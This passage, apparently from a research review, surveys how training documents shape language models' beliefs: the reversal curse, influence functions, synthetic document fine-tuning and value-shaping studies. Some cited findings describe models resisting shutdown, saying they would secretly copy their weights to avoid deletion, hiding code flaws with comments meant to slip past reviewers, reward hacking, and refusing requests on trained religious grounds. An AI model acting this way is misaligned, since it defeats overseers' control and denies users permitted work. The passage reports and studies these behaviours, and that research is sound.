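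Reversing an argument takes more care than reversing a description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B doesn't always produce something that follows from the original. "If there is pointless suffering, there is no good God" does not imply "If there is no good God, there is pointless suffering", though it does imply "If there is a good God, there is no pointless suffering". Berglund and colleagues suggest studying logical implications in future work, but their example pairs "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y", which doesn't follow.

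If the reversal curse extends to arguments, a model trained on an essay that always moves from suffering to atheism might bring up atheism when a user mentions suffering, but not bring up suffering when a user asks why anyone doubts God. A test that only checked whether the model goes from suffering to atheism would miss this.

### Reasoning before training

Lampinen and colleagues used Berglund's celebrities in the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning described in the first section. Their test offered four names to choose from, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did far worse. Fine-tuning had taught it which names tend to come at the end of training sentences, and it always chose those names, whatever description it was given.

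They also built datasets from nonsense words, so that nothing from pretraining could help. One dataset had a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated ten times with different opening phrases. The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". It again did better when the comparisons were in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, although the gap was smaller than for the celebrities.

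Another dataset tested syllogisms, with 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to pick the right statement about troff and yomp from six, in this case "All troff are yomp". It scored above chance after fine-tuning, but Lampinen and colleagues suspect that this was partly word association. A model that has often seen X next to Y, and Y next to Z, may give "All X include Z" a high probability without doing any logic. Word association fails for most forms of syllogism, for example when "all" becomes "some". The model did much better with the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

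The most realistic dataset consisted of 2,200 short articles in a roughly Wikipedia-like style. They described 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships between them but invented words for everything. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this dataset, and the other articles may have helped. A model that has read that birds include eagles can more easily work out the reverse, that eagles are a type of bird, if it has also read elsewhere that eagles have wings. Prompting still worked better overall, but even prompting helped very little on the hardest questions, which concerned categories about which the training text gave only one fact.

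Lampinen and colleagues then found a way to improve fine-tuning. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole training set in a prompt, followed by one document, and asked it to list everything it could infer from that document in light of the rest. They added this text to the training data and fine-tuned again. The model performed much better, and in many cases it beat what it could do with the training data in its prompt. On the celebrity reversals, it did about as well either way.

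The new text only spelled out what the original sentences already implied, so it added no outside information. Synthetic document fine-tuning, covered in the next section, also benefits from having implications written out. On the web, readers may write out an essay's implications when they discuss what it would mean if the essay were right.

Training on the added material also worked better when each sentence was a separate example than when the sentences stayed together in documents. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that once a document has stated a fact, a restatement a few lines later is easy to predict, so the model learns little from it. If so, a model would learn less from an essay that repeats its conclusion ten times than from ten separate pages that each state it once.

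All these results come from two sizes of one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and nonsense words may make the tasks artificially hard. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model performed considerably worse than before with the data in its prompt. The smaller version sometimes did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning may therefore be a different size for ordinary prose or stronger models.

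### Tracing an answer back to its sources

The experiments so far start with a text and look for its effects. **Influence functions** start with an answer and estimate which training documents made it more likely. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changes, which is far too expensive to do for every document. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead:

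influence of document z on answer f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in weight space that most increases the loss on the document, and ∇f is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the answer. H describes how much a change in each direction raises the loss on the rest of the training data. The influence is large and positive when the adjustment that helps the model predict the document also makes the answer more likely.

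Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of four Anthropic models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. In one answer, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the most influential documents shared short strings of words with the answer but little else. One was about the Anglican church in colonial America, and another was about an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential documents had few words in common with the answer but shared its theme. They included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

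The same thing happened with other answers. For an arithmetic problem about a girl selling hair clips, an influential document for the smallest model was a legal text about clips on an elevator cable, while the influential documents for the largest model included solutions to math problems. In the smallest model, English documents had almost no influence on Korean or Turkish translations of an answer, but they had substantially more in the largest. For simple facts, such as which index measures inflation, even the smallest model drew on documents that contained the answer.

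Training on the atheism essay would mostly affect a small model's answers when they use the essay's words, but it could affect a large model's answers that share only its theme. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models also memorise more, so verbatim storage and abstraction both seem to increase with model size. A model that can recite an essay may therefore have learned more from it than the wording, and experiments on small models could underestimate how widely an argument affects a larger model's answers.

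At every model size, a document had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. This agrees with the reversal curse, and the evidence comes from ordinary pretraining data rather than invented facts.

Grosse and colleagues also found that influence is spread over many documents. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a document multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. For the eight answers whose scores they plotted, no document reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They searched only part of the training data, so they may have missed some more influential documents. Still, one essay seems unlikely to decide an answer on a subject that many people have written about.

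Newer work checks whether the documents that influence functions pick out are responsible for a model's answers. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia and looked at the sentences with the most influence on facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Among the top ten, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. They also trained a second model without the sentences that supported the tested facts, and its accuracy was only 3.2 percentage points lower than the first model's 20.5%. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the small drop suggests that these models got many of their correct answers from indirect evidence or from guesses about which name is likely.

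The method may exaggerate the role of wording. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the influential sentences were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to a step in the calculation that gives extra weight to very short texts. *Concept Influence* (2026) argues that tracing a single answer favours documents with similar phrasing, and instead traces the directions inside a network that represent a concept. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that influence functions did badly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour. The contrast between small and large models is probably too strong to be an artefact, since Grosse and colleagues used the same method on both, but individual rankings are less reliable.

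### When an argument is likely to stay context-bound

If hundreds of sites copied an essay with an original argument against God and nobody discussed it, the training data would contain the argument in only one wording and order, with no text that stated its consequences or answered questions about it. A model trained on those copies could probably recite the essay from its opening lines. But it might well not mention the argument when a user asks for reasons to doubt that God exists, and it would be even less likely to apply the argument to prayer. A small model would be especially likely to have these gaps.

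Philosophers, novelists and preachers, by contrast, have retold the argument from suffering for centuries, starting sometimes from God and sometimes from suffering, and often in order to reject it. A large model can already explain it in any words the user likes, so one more essay would add little. A new argument has the most to add, but it is also the most likely to stay context-bound. An author who hopes to influence models with one would do better to get other people to restate it, question it and work out what follows from it than to polish the original.

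## From a stated claim to its consequences

Few essays are independently restated thousands of times, but an experimenter can generate that many restatements and train a model on them. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), and it provides much of the evidence on whether models apply a claim beyond the texts that state it.

### Making the documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out a procedure that later studies have largely kept:

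1. Choose a claim. One of theirs was that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual advice is 350°F).
2. Describe in detail a world in which the claim holds, and list the key facts about it.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list kinds of document that might mention it, such as recipes, textbooks and news articles, and sketch specific ideas for each kind.
4. Have the model write several documents for each idea.
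5. Have it revise them to remove placeholder names, inconsistencies and stray statements of the truth.
6. Train the target model on the results as plain text, as if they were more pretraining data.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step made a drastic difference. They later found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the description of the world, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. The documents apparently need to be consistent with one another, and revision had been fixing the inconsistent drafts.

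The method has since become more systematic. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) combines eighteen document types with six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the claim. A document may state the claim outright, take it for granted, mention it in passing or elaborate on it. A final edit removes any hedging or allusion to the truth.

Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, at a cost of about $80. Training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents was typically enough to implant a claim, though the least plausible claims needed more.

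The documents also state some of the claim's consequences directly. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, readers will want to know whether the year is still the same length, so the description of that world has to include an answer, which the documents then repeat. A test question about a consequence may therefore nearly paraphrase something in the training text. Effects further from the original claim are better evidence that the model worked out the consequences itself. One model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

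### Which claims models accept

Wang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and several other models, usually with 40,000 documents per claim. Their twelve false claims fell into three groups. The first concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as the launch of a $5 billion AI project called Gateway (the real one was Stargate, at $500 billion). The second concerned earlier events, such as twelve countries bidding for the 2034 World Cup (Saudi Arabia was the only bidder). The third, which they called egregious, included the cake temperature and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

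Four kinds of question measured the model's belief in the false story. The first was multiple choice and asked for details of the story. The second, also multiple choice, offered the true and false versions side by side. The third was open-ended, and another model classified each answer as fitting the true or false version. The fourth and hardest gave the model full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked it to reason about which was real.

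On the first three, the models mostly answered in line with the false claims. On the fourth, scores fell steadily as the claims became less plausible, and Wang and colleagues concluded that SDF can insert all but the most implausible claims. Neither translating the questions into other languages nor further training on unrelated mathematics made much difference. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

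Wang and colleagues also used a linear probe, which classifies a sentence as true or false using a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. Researchers choose the weights using sentences they already know to be true or false, then apply the probe to new ones. Wang and colleagues built theirs from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect English–Spanish translations, and it was right about 95% of the time on simple statements about cities and numbers. After SDF, the probe tended to classify the false claims as true and the real facts as false.

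### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues asked how closely an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time. The claims covered the three earlier groups and a new group of "subtle" technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.

They compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), designed to be as convincing as possible, and kept the best one for each claim. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the model's weights directly to replace one association with another, such as "350°F" with "450°F" as the temperature for baking cakes.

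Their first test was whether the model uses the claim when nobody asks about it. They had the cake model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. The second test was whether the model keeps to the claim when challenged. Besides running the four-turn debate described in the first section, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The third test used probes.

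| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in tasks and estimates | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly, but less in tasks for egregious claims |
| Keeps the claim when challenged | Often gives it up | Fails | Mostly, except for some egregious claims |
| Ordinary truth probe classifies the claim as true | Mostly | Mostly not | Mostly, except for the most egregious claims |
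| Stricter probe fails to detect the falsehood | Rarely | Rarely | Only for the most plausible claims |

The ordinary probe is weak evidence of how deeply a model holds a claim, because it also classified prompted claims as true, even though the prompted models often abandoned those claims in an argument.

For the stricter probe, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these subjects and tested them on the sixtieth. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probes identified, because the probes seemed to rely partly on features associated with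 hypothetical scenarios and how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents used words like "surprising" and "unconventional" far more often than web pages do.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and told it to examine its own knowledge critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. Reasoning for longer made almost no difference to whether the model found the truth. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F. Once the model had taken a position in its reasoning, it rarely changed it. Alexander's dilemma assumed that a model able to think for itself would go far beyond anything an essay could add. This model reasoned from the claims implanted in training, though a stronger model might do better.

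SDF worked worst on claims that conflict with basic knowledge. One example is the gravity model from the first section, which gave contradictory answers. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The probability the untrained model gave to the false option predicted SDF's success fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 on four of five tests. Sutradhar and Roger found that most of the egregious claims were hard to implant in a newer set of small models.

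### Variety matters most for distant questions

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on sets of 40,000 documents that differed only in variety. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of one description, while the most varied came from about 20,000 different prompts. Variety hardly mattered on direct questions about the claim, but models trained on the varied documents did much better on practical tasks, causal questions and estimates.

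Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern with invented biographies, but their networks needed variety even to answer a direct question. A large model can apparently learn to state a claim from paraphrases alone, but needs training on the claim in many settings before it applies it elsewhere. An experimenter who asked only direct questions would miss this difference. Wang and colleagues had found paraphrases about as good as full documents, but they compared them on the question that describes both worlds, which doesn't test consequences.

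A claim can also turn up in answers on distant topics without the model having reasoned its way from one to the other. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes brought up the subject in answers to distantly related questions, whether or not they took the false side. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a short tag in front of each synthetic document. If a model trained on the atheism essay mentions God in an answer about hospital funding, the training may only have made it more likely to bring up God. The experimenter has to check whether its position on hospital funding has changed.

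### Neighbouring beliefs in small models

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a LessWrong post, uses probes to measure how implanting a claim in a model changes the model's related beliefs. It covers two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and three of Wang and colleagues' egregious claims. For each claim, the author wrote 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, 20 negations of those statements and 20 unrelated controls. For example, if astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools are more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. The probe gave each statement a probability of being true before and after training.

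| Claim | Model | Change in the claim | Change in its consequences | Change in their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking advice | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics varies by place | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Training shifted the smaller 3B model's responses about the consequences in the expected direction every time, but it also shifted the responses to unrelated controls. The 3B results may therefore reflect a general change in the model's responses as much as any inference from the claims. The larger model's responses to the controls mostly stayed the same, but its responses about the consequences clearly shifted for only one claim in three.

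The readings need some caution. Before any training, the probe gave the 3B model a probability of 0.68 for the claim that mathematics varies by place, and it is hard to believe the model held that view. The consequences also followed only loosely from the claims. A school may leave its curriculum alone after a new dwarf planet is discovered, whereas someone who thinks cakes bake at 450°F and is writing code for an oven has to use that number. This difference may be why Slocum and colleagues found much stronger effects, though their main model was also far larger.

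Training on false claims also narrowed the gap between the probe's readings for plain truths and plain falsehoods. In the 8B model, the average gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so the falsehood of the claims may not be the cause. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, although their scores on standard tests of ability held up.

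### Is this belief?

A common objection to all these measures is that language models may have no definite beliefs, only a loose collection of belief-like tendencies that different questions bring out. A model can also score well by pretending to believe a claim. Slocum and colleagues told a model without SDF training to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on the open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The SDF models held up better under scrutiny, so pretence doesn't fully explain their answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) still counts role-play and sensitivity to context as open problems for SDF. It argues that checking whether an implanted belief has taken hold is essentially the same problem as finding out what any other model believes.

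In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes added such comments to its code, as if the claim were true. Yet when it was shown the true and false versions side by side, it almost always identified the claim as false.

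The side-by-side question is the better test of whether a model could recover the truth. It is less useful for finding out whether an essay influences the answers people get, because people who ask a chatbot for help, for example about a sick relative, rarely give it two descriptions of the universe and ask which is real.

Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment shows why high scores need careful interpretation. They trained a single model to accept whatever claim appeared in a marked part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 claims, it acted on new claims without citing the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. Its scores rose further when they rewarded it for never mentioning the prompt, but they point out that the reward may only have taught it not to say where the claim came from. Models trained on documents about a single claim still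 defended that claim better under challenge than this model did.

They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through the network into words the model is likely to produce. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" while the model processed a false claim. The original model showed many of them. An SDF model showed few for the claim it had been trained on, but still showed them for other false claims. If training had simply made the model more likely to accept falsehoods in general, these words would have become rarer for the other claims too.

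### Combining facts across documents

A model usually has to combine a claim with something else it knows to infer the claim's consequences through out-of-context reasoning. Berglund and colleagues' test with Pangolin, a fictional German-speaking chatbot, required only one step of inference.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) studies questions that require combining two facts. The researchers fine-tuned a model on an invented fact, "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", and then asked who created Kevin's favorite programming language. The model had to combine the new fact with one from pretraining, that Guido van Rossum created Python. Models often did this without writing out any steps. When both facts were invented and came from different documents, models failed unless they could write out their reasoning. They could also answer without written reasoning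 if the two invented facts appeared together in training.

A model can also learn a conclusion that no document states. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites models that, after training on examples of insecure code, could describe their own code as insecure. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a primer on the subject, suggests that in some cases like this, part of the reasoning happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to store its data.

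Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and found that they can link two or three real-world facts this way. They did better when the prompt repeated the question or included filler, such as counting to 300, which gives the model more computation before it answers. The facts came from ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show that newer models can combine two claims that each appeared in a single obscure document. But current assistants can usually reason in writing, which removes much of the difficulty, provided they recall the claims.

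### From facts to arguments

Drawing a conclusion about prayer from atheism looks similar to answering the question about Kevin, because the essay supplies one premise and pretraining supplies the other. A model that accepts the essay's conclusion should therefore draw that conclusion easily. A consequence that depends on two unfamiliar premises from two different essays would be harder to infer.

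The bigger obstacle is that the model may not accept the claim. A recipe that says to preheat the oven to 450°F treats the temperature as settled, whereas an essay arguing against God's existence implies that some people believe in God. A model trained on the essay could therefore learn only that "some people argue that there is no God", as the author-mixture account would predict, and its own answers would stay the same. SDF documents leave out the disagreement that would suggest this reading.

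A contested conclusion also has a lot of text against it, and Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models resolve conflicts partly by how often each claim appears. But atheism isn't implausible the way an inverse cube law is. Many writers hold it, so a model should give it a substantial probability from the start, and plausible claims were the easiest to implant. The experiments on facts don't show which influence is stronger, because the claims with the most text against them were also the least plausible.

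The scoring would also need to change. Slocum and colleagues discarded answers that didn't clearly favour the true or false version. That is reasonable for a question about oven temperature, but an assistant asked about God usually says that people disagree. If 90 of 100 answers were neutral, nine favoured atheism and one favoured theism, this method would report that 90% favoured atheism. Slocum and colleagues tested only facts, and they list normative beliefs among the questions their work leaves open. Researchers have since used SDF for opinions and values too, and Anthropic uses it to train Claude.

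Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used training texts that came closer to arguing for a view. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to cheat this way can become harmful more generally. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable can prevent the wider harm, much as Tan and colleagues' instruction kept Spanish from spreading. To test whether documents could have the same effect as the instruction, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 texts that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

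After training on the documents, the model seemed convinced by them. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied that view in related tasks, defended it in debate and rated its own cheating more favourably. When it was then trained to cheat, it became more harmful than models that had learned to cheat without first training on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models. The instruction, by contrast, had the intended effect.

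In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't make. After a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences noticeably more often when answering moral questions. Neither the documents nor the training in cheating produced as large a shift alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association that shapes later learning, but doesn't easily override an old one. This explanation is tentative because they used one model and one training environment, and the two sets of documents also differed in size and subject.

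If this holds for other subjects, an essay's conclusion could pass every test of belief depth while the model kept the related associations it learned in pretraining. For example, a model might agree that people can be moral without God, and argue for it well, but still draw on its earlier association between atheism and immorality if later training made it more atheist.

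## Documents that argue for a view, tested on distant questions

Most persuasive writing deals with questions like whether factory farming is wrong, which can't be settled by a test the way the right oven temperature for a cake can. Two research projects from 2026 trained models on documents that favour one side of such questions, then asked the models about other subjects. One found that the effect stayed close to the documents' subject, and the other found that it spread from questions about animals to questions about people.

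### A change of sentiment that stayed local

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis (finding conditions that would never have harmed the patient). The training shifted the models' sentiment on direct questions about these subjects, but not their answers to tangentially related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks, where a view could affect the work without anyone asking about it. As a hypothetical example, such a model might describe battery cages more harshly than before but still choose the cheapest eggs when planning a school menu.

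Training on liberal or conservative conversations, by contrast, did affect results on a downstream task, the gender-bias test mentioned in the first section. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences affects a model's actions more readily than training on beliefs implanted as facts.

The study's abstract names no models and gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the lack of a shift could mean no effect or one too small to detect. The comparison between conversations and documents is also uneven. People who argue about politics online also argue about gender, so the gender-bias task may have been closer to the conversations than any downstream task was to the gig economy. The abstract also describes the documents as implanting factual information, so they may have reported unflattering facts about factory farming without arguing that it is wrong.

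A LessWrong post, *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, reports a similar pattern. Its author trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents in which a prestigious research group, the Machine Cognition Consortium, concludes in 2027 that the most advanced "long-horizon" language models count as moral persons. The model then scored highly on Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. The author also asked 50 questions about an AI that steals bitcoin from its user and says it deserves the money for degrading, unpaid work. The fine-tuned model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, while the original model almost never did.

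The author then had another model hold long conversations with the fine-tuned one, five for each of seven scenarios. When the subject was AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person and said it would secretly copy its weights to avoid deletion. The documents had granted personhood to 11 models from 2027, which did not include Qwen3. In five workplace scenarios, the fine-tuned model behaved much like the original. In one of these, it was asked to delete an AI system that had said it wanted to continue existing, and in another it had to choose between a human's needs and an AI's. The remaining scenario was hard to interpret because the fine-tuned model kept inventing the results of its own actions.

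The author suspects that the model needs a cue such as "2027" or "long-horizon" before it uses what it learned. Many of the belief-depth questions contained "long-horizon", which may have inflated those scores. A model can apparently pass several tests of belief depth because the questions share a distinctive phrase with the training documents.

### From animals to people

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report a wider effect from fewer documents. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, write about 2,500 documents of up to 2,500 tokens each. Their template drew on 50 institutions, 40 fields and eight document types, and included instructions to use an authoritative tone and realistic statistics. In one memo, a professor tells an urban planning commission that a Singapore park cut the displacement of urban foxes by 65%. Throughout the documents,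 caring for animals consistently improves efficiency, innovation or sustainability. The template also included the claim that empathy for non-human beings comes naturally to an AI assistant once its developers have trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest.

For comparison, the researchers generated a similar number of questions about animals, each with a compassionate answer from an assistant. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the documents and another on the questions and answers. Both copies started from the version Meta had already trained as an assistant.

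The researchers tested the models on ANIMA, a benchmark of 26 questions that they helped develop. Many of the questions involve decisions that affect animals, without asking whether animals matter. In one, a farmer needs to plan spraying for an aphid outbreak on 1,200 acres of corn. In another, a marine biologist has discovered creatures called Klyr on deep-sea vents and wonders whether to bring dozens back to the laboratory. A language model grades each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the answer suggests ways to reduce harm or notices effects on animals that the user did not mention. A model that refuses to discuss the problem scores badly.

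The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the model trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh then used the same pipeline to produce documents about urban density. They chose density because they regard it, like animal welfare, as a left-wing cause, so a general shift to the left should affect models trained on either set of documents. After both models had also trained on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers, the model trained on the animal welfare documents scored 55.7% on ANIMA, and the model trained on the density documents scored 44.8%.

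Brazilek and Tidmarsh also asked questions about people. In one, a user wants to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside the office every morning. An answer passes if it shows compassion for the homeless person. The animal model did better than the density model, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand if the choice of documents made no difference (p = 0.007). They report that the animal documents never mentioned humans. Professors and planners appear in the samples, so they presumably mean that the documents never mentioned humans as needing compassion.

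Scores on standard tests of power-seeking, acceptance of human correction and resistance to jailbreaks did not change significantly. On Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own questions, however, the animal model deferred less to users and was more reluctant to give up either compassion or ability to gain the other.

### How much of the gap is compassion?

The gap between 76.8% and 40.4% is hard to attribute to the difference between documents and conversations. Both models trained on around 2,500 examples, but the document model learned from every token, while the conversation model learned only from the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens. The document model therefore trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion, about 27 times as many as the conversation model's 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and describe the result as a comparison of two whole training pipelines.

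The short replies may also have lowered scores on ANIMA, which gives credit for the considerations an answer raises. A model that has learned to answer in 74 tokens has little room to raise them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh do not report a test with answers of equal length.

ANIMA scores also rise for reasons unrelated to animals. The score of Llama's base model rose from 10.2% to 20.4% after training on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers with little about animals. The score of the model trained on animal questions and answers rose from 40.4% to 51.7% after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Part of any gain may come from learning to answer in the way the benchmark rewards.

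The urban density control addresses much of this problem, because both sets of documents had the same format and came from the same pipeline. The 11-point gap is therefore a better estimate of what the animal content added than the 36-point gap. The 11-point gap may still understate the immediate effect, since the later training weakens it.

The judge is another weak point, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write documents from the same template, training on Gemini's led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. They suggest that a model optimised for following instructions broadly may write better training data. But the judge may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. In one sample verdict, it passed an answer for epistemic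 humility even though it found most of the listed signs missing, and it praised the authority of the answer's statistics. Since the template specified authoritative documents full of statistics, the trained model may have scored well partly because of its style. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet checked the judge against human graders.

ANIMA also has only 26 questions. Running it 30 times gave a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, but that doesn't account for how much the scores might change with different questions. Training a second model on the same documents might also change the result, and some of the comparisons used a single training run each. Brazilek and Tidmarsh made many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few of the findings are probably due to chance.

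The result for people rests on even less evidence. The list of question categories includes only five questions on human compassion, and the models had so little training as assistants that their answers often turned into gibberish or other languages. The documents may also have been more closely related to those questions than they seem, because they kept repeating "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings", phrases that also apply to a homeless person. A model that learned to raise welfare whenever it gives advice would do better on questions about people without having extended any conclusion about animals to humans.

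The documents never state that anyone should care about animals, which is the experiment's most important limitation for the wider question. Brazilek and Tidmarsh wanted to link compassion with good outcomes, and they avoided explicit ethical arguments to keep the model from copying moralising phrases. The experiment therefore gives evidence about the effect of repeating that link, supported by invented statistics, but not about what a model would do after reading the philosopher's case against factory farming.

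### Why the results may differ

The two projects' results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Almost all of ANIMA's questions concern animals or decisions that affect them, so most fall under "same topic" or "consequence" on the scale from the first section. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also found a shift on direct questions. The results do conflict on the farmer's spraying plan, which resembles a downstream task, and on the few questions about people.

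The link to the assistant could explain much of that conflict. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained two further models on 5,400 documents each. One set linked compassion to AI systems, and the other had every mention of AI filtered out. The model trained on the linked documents was noticeably more compassionate towards animals. The template for those documents also referred more openly to "non-human entities", so the mention of AI may not be the only cause.

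In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim, which was false. The model acted as though it believed the claim when the prompt told it that it was Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. So documents can change what a model does as an assistant without changing what it treats as true in general. A document about the gig economy that never mentions an assistant has no such direct way to change the assistant's behavior.

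Conversations affect a model more directly, because they train it to state the view as the assistant. In *Ethics based refusals without ethics based refusal training*, a LessWrong post, the author fine-tuned a base model from the French company Mistral on 6,000 questions and answers. The assistant spoke as a Catholic in 45% of them, answered ordinary questions in another 45%, and declined in the remaining 10% for reasons unrelated to morality, such as an unclear question. None of the examples showed a refusal on Catholic grounds. After training, the model refused about 80% of roughly 40 requests that conflicted with Catholic teaching, compared with 8% of unrelated requests.

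Without the examples of non-moral refusals, the model refused only 17%. It had learned Catholic opinions either way, but it seldom acted on them unless its training also included examples of an assistant declining requests. A null result on a downstream task could have the same cause. A model might hold a new view of factory farming and still write the menu it was asked for, because nothing in its training suggests that an assistant should object.

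The author repeated the experiment with an invented religion, Gramenism, which worships an Eternal Blade of grass and forbids bread made from a single grain. The model refused about 60% of the requests that broke the religion's rules. Its pretraining data had no Gramenists to imitate, though it had many examples of religious people refusing things on principle. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that training on narrow opinions can also change a model's politics, which the next section covers.

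The amount of data is a less promising explanation. The moral personhood experiment used 6,903 documents, more than the 2,500 to 5,400 that Brazilek and Tidmarsh used in most of their experiments, yet its effect spread less. The models also differed in size, but Wang and colleagues found that larger models were no more resistant to implanted claims than smaller ones.

The model's existing opinions may matter more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose animal welfare partly because developers pay little attention to it in training, which leaves the model with few fixed answers. Developers have more reason to train for balance on labour policy or medical advice. But a settled view on the documents' own subject can't fully explain the result, since sentiment on the direct questions did move. More probably, the model already had settled answers to the distant questions. For example, it may already have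 a usual way of planning a menu, and a slightly lower opinion of factory farming may not be enough to change it.

### The missing experiment

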